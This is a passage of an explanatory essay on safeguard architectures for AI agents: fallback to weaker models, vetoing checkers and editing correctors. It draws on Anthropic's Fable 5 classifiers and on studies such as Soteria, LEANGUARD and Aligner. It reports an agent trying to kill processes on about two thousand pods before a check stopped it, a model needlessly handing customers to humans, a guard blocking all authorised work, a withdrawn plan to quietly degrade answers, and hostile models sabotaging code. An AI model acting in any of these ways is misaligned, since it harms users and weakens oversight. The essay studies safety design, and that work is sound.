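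The improvement mostly helped clinicians and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The fallback is a real loss for these users, and better accuracy alone won't remove it because the classifiers are meant to catch such work. Anthropic's remedy is to check who is asking instead of what they ask, by letting life-science organisations apply for access with fewer restrictions.

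False alarms can also cost users money. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier stopped before any output, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charged separately for the Opus answer, so a toxicologist with a legitimate question could pay for both.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, also found that they differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic measured the 5% and 85% figures on Fable 5, so they may not hold for Fable 5.2.

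### When the same flag leads to a block

Users of the Claude apps can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a weaker model, so the classifier has only a veto.

For developers who build their own products on Fable 5, the default is a veto. Their program receives a refusal with a reason, and Opus answers only if they have set up the fallback, which they must do on every request. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as a retry button often build their own requests and can omit the setting. The same question could then get an answer from Opus when the user first sends it and a refusal when the user presses "retry".

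Anthropic also varies the response by subject. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 instead of passing them to another model.

### Protection against users, not against the model

Fable 5's fallback protects against people who misuse the model, but not against a model with aims of its own. The classifiers look for subjects in which a user could do serious damage, and a model could deliberately sabotage a company's payroll program without touching on any of those subjects.

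Anthropic trusts Opus 4.8 with flagged requests because the weaker model can do less harm, which here means giving less help to a malicious user. Anthropic did not choose it for being better behaved. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for deception and other harmful conduct by the model itself.

The same model can be the trusted component for one subject and the strong component for another. Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer, but it hands some hacking requests to Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 is less capable in that field. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5 and hands dual-use biology requests down to it.

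The system card assesses the danger from a misaligned model separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a separate section on that danger and describes other measures against it, including monitoring the company's internal use, reviewing code changes, and using sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). Switching to a backup model in a similar way could help guard against a misaligned model, but it would require a detector for sabotage and a backup that was either too weak to plan sabotage or trustworthy for some other reason.

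The fallback also gives no protection if somebody steals the model. According to the system card, a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that worked differently and applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections.

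According to the original system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Possible methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it wrote, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described it as a quiet switch to a lesser model, but the system card had ruled out switching models.

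Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by WinBuzzer, said the hidden safeguard could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's position, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

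Anthropic gave way within 48 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it must withstand people probing it. It said a hidden one could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false alarms. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. According to a revised system card dated 11 June, flagged requests of this kind fall back to Opus, as in the other areas. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

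Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit, since attackers can learn something about where the boundary lies from each visible switch. But a hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. An engineer who sees a notice can use another tool or complain. Without the notice, a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and the engineer may build on it. Anthropic would also lose the complaints that help it find false alarms, so it would be harder to confirm that they are rare.

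### One name, two models

Even a visible switch makes it harder to say how good Fable 5 is. Mythos 5 was not open to the public, so outside testers could not test the model without its safeguards. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used index of model performance, found that Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 8% of the index's tasks and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback and 94th with refusals counted as failures. The gap between the two scores implies that Opus 4.8 gave about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

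Testers could also miss the switch, because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer. For developers' own programs, Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, because later answers carry no marker of a switch once a conversation has moved to Opus 4.8. According to paddo, many ordinary users were convinced in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside tester showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

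Anthropic reported results for Fable 5.1 with and without safeguards in the same table. The safeguarded public version scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

A benchmark score for such a system also goes out of date when Anthropic retunes a classifier or changes the backup. Anthropic did both for biology between June and August, so the same science test of Fable 5 could give different results in those two months even if the model itself had not changed.

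## Veto: the trusted component can only block

A component with only a veto blocks the actions it finds dangerous, and the strong component has to come up with something else. The vetoing component doesn't need to be able to rescue the machine, as a backup controller does, or answer the question, as a fallback model does.

### Why a weak component may be fit to refuse

Judging an action is often easier than producing a good one. An airline's customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the booking, apply the fare rules and make the right changes in the right order. A program that reviews a cancellation may only need to check whether the agent first confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip.

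*LEANGUARD* could prove that the policy forbade the action in all 1,613 policy refusals from its customer-service tests, but it found permitted substitutes for only 88 of them, about one in eighteen. A program could not fix most of the others by correcting a wrong value, often because the agent had skipped an earlier step or had not asked for the customer's approval. Only the agent could go back and do those things.

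A veto also limits the damage that the trusted component can do. Auto GCAS can take over an F-16's controls, so a fault in it could fly the plane into the ground. A component with only a veto can miss a dangerous command or hold up useful work, but it can't issue commands. A designer can therefore give a veto to a component that isn't reliable enough to be given control.

There are rules that a veto cannot enforce, however good the judge. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress single actions or insert new ones. They use the term safety property for a rule whose violation nothing can later repair. If *P*(σ) means that the sequence of actions σ obeys the rule, then

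not *P*(σ) implies not *P*(σ′) for every σ′ that begins with σ

A veto suits rules whose violation cannot be undone, such as a ban on opening a certain file, because the monitor can step in just before the first forbidden action. It does not suit rules that require an action, such as releasing every resource a program takes, because the monitor could refuse actions forever without making the program release anything.

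### Doing nothing has to be safe

Ligatti and colleagues assume that an empty sequence of actions obeys every rule, because a program that has not started has not broken any. A designer who relies on a veto likewise assumes that taking no action in the real world breaks no rules.

Blocking a coding agent's action is usually safe. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (units of software running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Claude Code's automatic check stopped the commands, and the jobs kept running. The agent could have waited all night for an answer, and the only harm would have been the delay.

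For an aircraft in a dive the assumption is false. Engineers distinguish fail-safe from fail-operational systems, though definitions vary from one author to another.

 

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) quotes a pair of definitions in which a fail-safe system fails to a state that is safe in its context, while a fail-operational system keeps working with no loss of performance after any single failure. A veto is enough for a fail-safe system, but a fail-operational system needs a component that can act.

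Cars fall between the two. A driverless car in trouble can usually stop, and engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work by Stolte and colleagues, who point out that this condition may still carry more risk than people accept in a safe state. A car stopped in a motorway lane is one example.

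Office work can also reach a point where stopping does harm. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that recovery must account for what an agent's tools have already done, since a retry may repeat a change in the outside world. If an agent cancels a passenger's old flight and a check then blocks the purchase of the new one, the passenger has no flight. *Soteria* reports a similar case from a run without a check. The agent upgraded a booking to business class, apparently because the airline's rules let business passengers cancel, and then cancelled it. A monitor that allowed the upgrade and blocked only the cancellation would have left the customer with an expensive ticket for an unwanted trip. Stopping therefore has to be safe at every point where the component might block, not just at the start of the job.

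Even where inaction is safe, it can prevent useful work. In a second benchmark, *LEANGUARD* tested a check that let agents read records but refused every change to them. Success at harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it stayed at about 75% in telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required a change. In the simulated medical application, the check even stopped agents from registering patients, which keeps the database safe but could delay treatment.

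### Proposal, check, block and revision

Most agents with a vetoing checker work in a loop. The agent proposes an action and the checker examines it. If the checker blocks it, the agent gets a refusal and proposes something else.

*Soteria*, from researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, has a monitor that keeps a record of every action the agent has carried out. When the agent proposes another, the monitor adds it to the record provisionally, without a result, and tests whether the longer record would still obey every rule. One rule for the airline tasks is, in simplified form:

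for every cancellation *c* there is a flown-status check *d*, such that *d* comes before *c*, both concern the same reservation, and *d* found that the customer has not flown yet

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The agent looks it up, and the monitor allows this because no rule restricts lookups. The agent then proposes the cancellation. The provisional record contains a cancellation but no check of whether any flights have been flown, so the monitor blocks the action and names the missing step. The agent runs the check, finds no flown flights, and proposes the cancellation again, which the monitor allows. The veto made the agent follow the right order without the monitor carrying out any of the steps itself.

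After a block, the agent can also fall back on a plan that shows which steps remain. Its language model writes this plan before the agent acts, setting out the task's steps and branches, and a program verifier tests whether every path obeys the rules. If the plan fails, the model receives the error and can try up to eight more times. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini, 48.5% of plans passed at the first attempt and 95.6% passed within eight retries. The plan also helps with rules that a veto cannot enforce, such as reading each file back after writing it, because the verifier can reject a plan that omits the later step.

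The researchers tested four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. With *Soteria* the agents never broke a rule, while none of the four comparison systems kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, were:

| Benchmark | Completed, no check | Completed without a violation, no check | Completed with *Soteria*, all without a violation |
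|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (long computer tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Much of the gain in retail probably came from the plan. Without it, Opus handed customers to a human in 23 tasks that required a change to an order. In the paper's example, Opus had already gathered everything it needed but still handed the customer over, a kind of hesitation that a veto cannot correct.

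Another experiment isolates the effect of the veto better. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with a verified plan but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% without breaking a rule. With the monitor, it still completed 62%, all without breaking a rule. GPT-5.4-mini went from 54% completed and 50% completed without a violation to 60% on both measures. When the monitor blocked forbidden actions, these agents found permitted ways to complete the tasks, so the veto made them safer without lowering their completion rates.

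The Toolathlon results are less encouraging, since Opus completed fewer tasks with *Soteria* than without it, although more of them were free of violations. The perfect safety record also needs some qualification, because the researchers used the same rules to block actions and to score them, and they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. When they ran the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, average success was 50.8% with *Soteria* and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a rival monitor that has no plan, and the confidence intervals overlapped. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents with *Soteria* and 32 cents without any check.

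Every loop of this kind needs a rule for an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the run ends as a failure once the agent uses up its retries, so the veto is final. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently block the action and send a person the full history. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so the user makes the final decision.

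### People and automatic checks as holders of the veto

This final say may not offer much protection. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat.

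Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when the decision is larger. Asking people to approve a long series of small requests seems to be a poor use of their judgement.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in the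 work they did or the risks they took. The percentages also don't measure how common such harm is in ordinary sessions.

All of these comparisons come from a company testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The automatic check did much worse in an outside test. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports that researchers gave an earlier version of the check 128 scenarios that varied in how clearly the user had expressed the request and how much damage a mistake could do. The check missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (115 of 142) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Many of the instructions were ambiguous, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands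 that were plainly dangerous. Judging an action is easier than producing one when the danger is visible in the command, but it can be just as hard when the judge has to work out what a person meant.

This makes it hard to assess the return to manual approval after repeated blocks. The approval request may reach the user late in a session, when testers caught the fewest dangerous commands. But a request that follows repeated refusals is unusual and might get more attention than a routine one. Anthropic's study did not test that situation.

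### The Verifier Tax

A veto is less useful when the agent is bad at finding another way to do the task after an action is blocked. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times under each of three designs. In the first, the agent acted directly. The second added a planning step and a verifier that could reject actions on general grounds, and the third also gave the verifier the company's specific rules.

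The researchers counted an episode as a safe success only if the agent reached the goal without a violation. The table gives the share of episodes that reached the goal, with safe successes in brackets.

| Model and task | No verifier | Verifier with general checks | Verifier with specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
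| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was also close to zero without the verifier, so the veto did not cause the low rate.

The verifier's instructions may be part of the explanation. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved made-up identifiers, such as customer or order numbers that the agent had never looked up. The published instructions required the verifier to approve any tool that searches for a customer, so a search under an invented name could pass. The verifier was also the same model as the agent, and a model that invents a customer number may well fail to detect that it is invented. A separate trusted component might have done better.

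The veto was not final either. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the agent's last proposal even if the verifier still objected. This is a serious weakness in principle, but only 28 episodes reached the limit, and only one of them succeeded. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results with the third rejection ending the episode, the completion rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. In the episodes that reached the limit, the verifier had given the same reason all three times, which suggests that more retries would not have helped.

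The researchers also measured recovery, the share of episodes that succeeded after at least one block. It ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero in retail, though that model's retail figure is based on only three safety rejections. The 21% is close to the model's overall completion rate of 23%, so the blocks themselves may have done little harm. Across the two designs with a verifier, 21.3% of episodes without any rejection or tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only rejections and 7.7% of those with both rejections and tool errors.

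The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B went from about 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100 with the rule-aware verifier. The planning step used some of the extra tokens, so the veto alone would add fewer.

### When the strong component cannot recover

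The contrast with *Soteria* suggests that the effect of a veto depends heavily on the agent. Opus 4.6 with a verified plan could usually find a permitted way to serve a customer, while the two small models seldom could. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the benefit of helping an agent after a block, over blocking alone, varied by model.

A refusal without a reason gives a weak agent little help in correcting its action. In *LEANGUARD*, agents that were told only that their action had not gone through met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 cases (5.5%). Adding reasons raised this to 9.1%. With bare refusals, overall task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. One small model made 271 blocked attempts at only 141 different actions. However, some of the refused actions were never allowed, so even a perfect agent would not have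 completed all of them.

Even a capable agent cannot complete a task if the checker keeps refusing an action the task requires. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in harmless and hostile conversations, compared two guards. One blocked 7.1% of the actions it checked, and 91.7% of the episodes with a block still ended in the correct safe state. The other blocked 32.2% of actions, and 64.6% of its episodes with a block ended in that state. In 101 harmless episodes, the stricter guard never approved an action that the user had authorised, and the agent failed in 100 of them.

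Even a low false-alarm rate can stop most long jobs from finishing if every false alarm ends the job. Suppose a job takes 500 harmless commands, and the check has the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured. If the errors were independent and each one ended the job, only about 13% of such jobs would finish (0.996⁵⁰⁰). If the agent recovered from nine false alarms in ten, about 82% would finish.

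If the strong component cannot recover from a veto, every blocked task goes unfinished. No legitimate work is lost when the agent could have succeeded only by breaking the rules. But a whole task is lost with each false alarm, and with each correct block where a permitted route existed and the agent failed to find it. The designer can save some of that work by blocking less, which lets more violations through, or by using a trusted component that can offer an alternative to the refused action.

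## Editing: the trusted component changes the action and lets it through

An editor can save the good part of a suspect action. In the branch-deletion case, it could restrict the command to local branches and keep the agent's work in finding the old ones. A veto or final authority would discard that work.

Editing is most attractive when the strong component is much better at the job than the trusted one and the strong component's mistakes are small. The editor then has to recognise one bad detail and know a safe alternative, which is easier than doing the whole job. Small changes also limit the damage from the editor's errors, because the rest of the action stays as the strong component proposed it.

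### The closest safe action

Control engineers have a precise version of this idea, the safety filter. At each moment, the filter computes which of the safe commands is closest to the one the strong controller proposed. If *p* is the proposed command and *u* is the command that the machine carries out, the filter chooses *u* to

minimise ‖*u* − *p*‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *h* is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and d*h*/d*t* is its rate of change. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. The constraint, which engineers call a barrier condition, therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at the edge. If the proposed command already meets the condition, it is itself the closest safe command, so it passes unchanged.

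The car driving at a wall shows how this works. Its margin is *h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂², where *x*₁ is its position and *x*₂ its speed. Position changes at the rate *x*₂, and speed changes at the rate *u*, the acceleration, which lies between −1 (full braking) and 1. The margin therefore changes at the rate −2*x*₂(1 + *u*), and the barrier condition that Hobbs and colleagues derive is

−2*x*₂(1 + *u*) + α(*h*) ≥ 0

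The simplest choice for α is a constant *k* times *h*. With *k* = 1 and the car moving towards the wall, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ −1 + *h*/(2*x*₂)

At position −10 and speed 4, the margin is 4 and the limit is −1 + 4/8 = −0.5. If the strong controller commands full acceleration, the filter changes the command to moderate braking. The table shows what happens to the same command at the same position but other speeds.

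| Speed | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 3 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4.47 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A simplex switch would pass full acceleration unchanged at speeds 2, 3 and 4, then brake fully once the margin was nearly gone. The filter starts braking earlier and brakes progressively harder. If the strong controller keeps commanding full acceleration from speed 4, the filter's braking rises from 0.5 to about 0.78 after one unit of time, while the margin falls from 4 to about 1.5. At the fastest rate the condition allows, the margin shrinks by about 63% per unit of time and never reaches zero.

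The designer can make the filter act later by choosing a larger *k*. At position −10 and speed 4, *k* = 2 would let the car coast, and *k* = 4 would let it accelerate fully. With a large *k*, the filter interferes less often but more abruptly, more like a switch.

### What the filter gains and what it requires

The main practical advantage of a filter is that its command changes gradually as the machine's state changes, which avoids the back-and-forth switching that can occur in a simplex system. The drawback is that it acts early. In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, the α term made the filters slightly more cautious than the switches. F-16 pilots disliked early recoveries and might well have found such a filter a nuisance.

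One filter can also deal with several dangers at once. The designer adds a barrier condition for each danger, and the filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies all the conditions. This avoids the conflicts that can arise between separate backups. But there may be no command that satisfies every condition, so Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for that case.

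The guarantee requires that, in every state in the safe set, at least one available command meets the condition. The car meets this requirement because full braking makes the first term of the condition zero, and α(*h*) is never negative inside the set. The margin also has to include speed as well as distance to the wall. Acceleration immediately changes speed but not distance, so if the margin were distance alone, its rate of change would not contain *u* and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

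Filters usually need more computing power than switches. When a machine's safe set has no formula, a switch such as a simplex monitor only has to simulate the backup's path, while a filter also has to calculate how each point on that path would move if the current state changed slightly.

Like a simplex proof, the filter's guarantee covers only a model of the machine. Engineers can allow for some error in the model by adding an unknown disturbance, such as wind, and requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within fixed bounds. Often they need to check only the extreme combinations of disturbance values. Wider bounds protect against more errors but leave the strong controller less freedom.

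### A filter for language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tried to apply this theory to language models. They trained a small model with one billion parameters to guard other models in simulated driving and shopping. In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart's total below a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. The margin was the budget minus the total, so the safety boundary was known exactly.

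The guard learned by trial and error in the simulator to estimate a value for each situation,

*V* = max over policies (min over time of the margin)

which is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything possible to stay safe. A negative value means that failure is no longer avoidable. On eight starting carts, the trained guard got under budget seven times, as often as the much larger GPT-4o, while the same small model without the training managed five.

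Pandya and colleagues also compared the guard with one that could only stop a simulated car. The stopping guard had the lowest failure rate, but its cars reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. The simulation also understated its failure rate, because each run ended when the guard stopped the car, and a real car at speed would have kept moving. The guard that could correct the steering had the highest success rate with all three driving models tested.

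The theory holds only in part, however. When this guard predicts a failure, it replaces the action with its own rather than making the smallest change, so it is exercising final authority, not editing. A minimal edit would have been hard to define, because the car could only steer left, steer right or go straight, and no action lies halfway between removing one item from a cart and removing another. In the driving task, the guard also detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail. Its training needed a simulator that reliably signals when something has gone wrong, which few office jobs have.

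### A small model that corrects a larger one

Most components that edit text don't use a safety margin and learn from examples of corrections. In an early demonstration, *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Peking University trained small models to take a question and a larger model's answer and write an improved answer. They reasoned that correcting an answer takes less capability than producing one, so one small corrector could serve many large models without access to their internal workings.

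For the training data, several open models answered about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving good answers as they were. The corrector first practised copying answers unchanged, then learned from the pairs of original and revised answers. The copying stage improved the final results, presumably because it taught the corrector to keep whatever needed no change.

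The researchers tested correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the answers of 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original. The score was

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector scored 23.8% for harmlessness and 21.9% for helpfulness, averaged over the 11 models. If there were no draws, 23.8% would mean the corrected answer was less harmful than the original in about 62 cases out of 100 and more harmful in 38. The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average for separate tests of empathy and summarising. The score only compares the two answers, so a win does not mean the corrected answer was safe.

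For GPT-4's answers, the same corrector scored 26.9% for harmlessness and 17.5% for helpfulness. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, it scored higher for helpfulness (26.6%) but lower for harmlessness (15.3%). A weaker editor can therefore make a stronger model's answers less harmful, though this one was trained partly on GPT-4's own corrections. The corrector helped less with a model that was already cautious. For Llama2-70B-Chat, it scored 2.4% and 4.1% for harmlessness on the two question sets, and helpfulness fell by 6.6% on one of them.

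Ji and colleagues list having to run a second model as a limitation and leave multi-turn conversations to future work. Their tests also involved answers that a person reads, whereas an edited command takes effect when it runs.

### Style and content

A small corrector may succeed because the corrections it makes are easy. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, set out this idea in a simple model. They represent an answer to a question *x* as

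φ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + θ₁*T*₁(*x*) + … + θₖ*T*ₖ(*x*)

where *f* is the content, each *T* is a style, such as politeness, and each θ is how strongly the model tends towards that style. Learning *f* takes a large model because it involves memorising knowledge. A corrector receives the finished answer, with *f* already in it, and has to learn only the adjustment *T*.

Some of Ji and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their smallest corrector scored 26.0% when it made GPT-4's replies more empathetic but only 2.3% when it revised GPT-4's summaries of conversations, which depend more on understanding the material. Across all 11 models, enlarging the corrector from 2 to 13 billion parameters raised the average harmlessness score only from about 22% to 26%, so avoiding offensive or plainly dangerous answers may not take much capability.

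The same picture implies that small editors will struggle when the harm is in the content, rather than largely in the style as with an insult. An editor needs some of the knowledge in *f* to notice a wrong drug dose or a command that deletes the wrong table.

Corrections can also work against each other. Ngweta and colleagues trained separate correctors for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness, and classifiers that decided whether an answer needed each correction. In a simulation with two correctors whose aims conflicted, each correction undid part of the other, and after five rounds the answer still did not satisfy both classifiers. When the aims were independent or in agreement, one or two corrections were enough.

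More recent work reduces the computation needed to run correctors. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) attach small sets of extra weights to the model that wrote the answer. One set identifies which of six harms, such as violence or social bias, is present and passes the answer to a corrector trained for that harm. The correctors can reuse the model's earlier computations, which saves time in long conversations.

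Two language models judged the corrections against the original answers. The trained correctors did well, but so did ordinary IBM Granite models given only an instruction to remove the harm, so special training may be unnecessary for this kind of editing. Campbell and colleagues note that their method handles only one harm per answer and that a correction may lose relevance to the question. The design also has a weakness as a trusted component because the corrector is mostly the same model as the one it corrects, so any blind spots that led to the harmful answer may affect the correction too.

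### Rewriting compared with refusing and trying again

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) directly compared editing with a veto. Their company, Responsible AI Labs, scores answers on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. The researchers collected 4,276 answers from four models and took the 426 that fell below the pass mark. They tried three remedies on each, with up to three attempts. The first was to discard the answer and ask the model again without saying what was wrong. The second was to have a separate safety-tuned model rewrite the answer. The third was to give the original model the criticism and let it revise its answer.

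| Remedy | Answers that then passed | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and retry | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Separate model rewrites | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Original model revises | 60.3% | 4.78 |

The separate editor fixed nearly all the failing answers by the company's standard, but made them 22.3% less useful than their average score of 4.70 before any remedy. The original model kept the answers as useful but fixed far fewer. In code, the hardest subject, the pass rate was 93.1% with the separate editor, 46.9% with self-revision and 33.1% with retrying.

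The 96.9% probably overstates how much safer the answers became. The separate editor had instructions to satisfy the same eight qualities that the company's system then scored, and no human checked the results. Few of the original problems concerned safety in the ordinary sense, since only 0.9% of all the answers failed on safety, while 93.0% failed on transparency. Revision also made 21 answers worse, out of the 169 that the original model failed to fix. The loss of usefulness is easier to believe, since a separate model measured it by other criteria.

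Editing can also undo a needless refusal. *RISA* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's first response and changes it only when the evidence conflicts with it. If the request looks unlike the examples used to calibrate the system, the system leaves the response unchanged. Removing content is easier for a weak editor than adding it. This system can replace a harmful answer with a refusal by itself, but to replace a needless refusal it has to get an answer from the original model.

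### Close in wording, different in effect

A safety filter's guarantee depends on the distance between commands. In the car, a command of 0.9 has nearly the same effect as a command of 1, so the closest safe command usually preserves most of the effect of the strong controller's command. In text and code, a small edit can reverse the effect. On many computers, the command `find . -mtime +30 -delete` deletes files that nobody has changed for more than 30 days. If an editor replaces the plus sign with a minus sign, the command deletes the recent files and keeps the old ones. Two programs can also do exactly the same thing with hardly a line in common.

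Ordinary language has the same problem. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports on a project that rewrote bad medical advice in training data. For comparison, the project also produced 685 paraphrases meant to preserve the bad advice. A language model judged the paraphrases to be about as bad as the originals on average, but when the researchers read some of them, they found that a small edit had changed "often considered harmless" to the much stronger claim "completely safe".

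Ji and colleagues controlled how much their corrector changed by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. The similarity between the corrected text and the original varied almost linearly with the strength of that pattern. A designer could use this to set the size of an edit. But size here means the number of characters changed, and nobody has shown how many characters must change before a given answer is safe.

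The barrier condition also needs a known boundary and a way to predict how each command changes the distance to it. A rule such as a spending limit supplies the boundary. For most work on a computer, nobody can calculate how far a command is from causing serious harm, so the editor has to rely on a judgement that may be wrong. Even with an exact rule, there may be no good edit. *LEANGUARD* could check its rules by proof, but its repairs usually failed.

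A weaker editor may also break something it doesn't understand. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. Its script blocks new orders for a minute, copies the records and then allows orders again. An editor might remove the first step because blocking orders looks harmful. The copy would then run while customers were still buying, and some orders could be missing from the new database. Running the original script or refusing to run it would have avoided this.

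Harm that the editor misses is dangerous because the action still goes ahead and the problem appears to have been fixed. AI control researchers have found that a weaker model's edits can remove much, but not all, of the sabotage from a hostile model's code while keeping a good part of the code's usefulness. An edited action therefore needs another check before it runs, and a veto or a fallback if it fails that check.

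### Local patches and full rewrites

The smallest edit changes only the words or lines that seem harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing which parts of a harmful text to rewrite, with five limits on how much could change. The best method made 37.6% of the texts safe under the tightest limit and 60.7% under the loosest.

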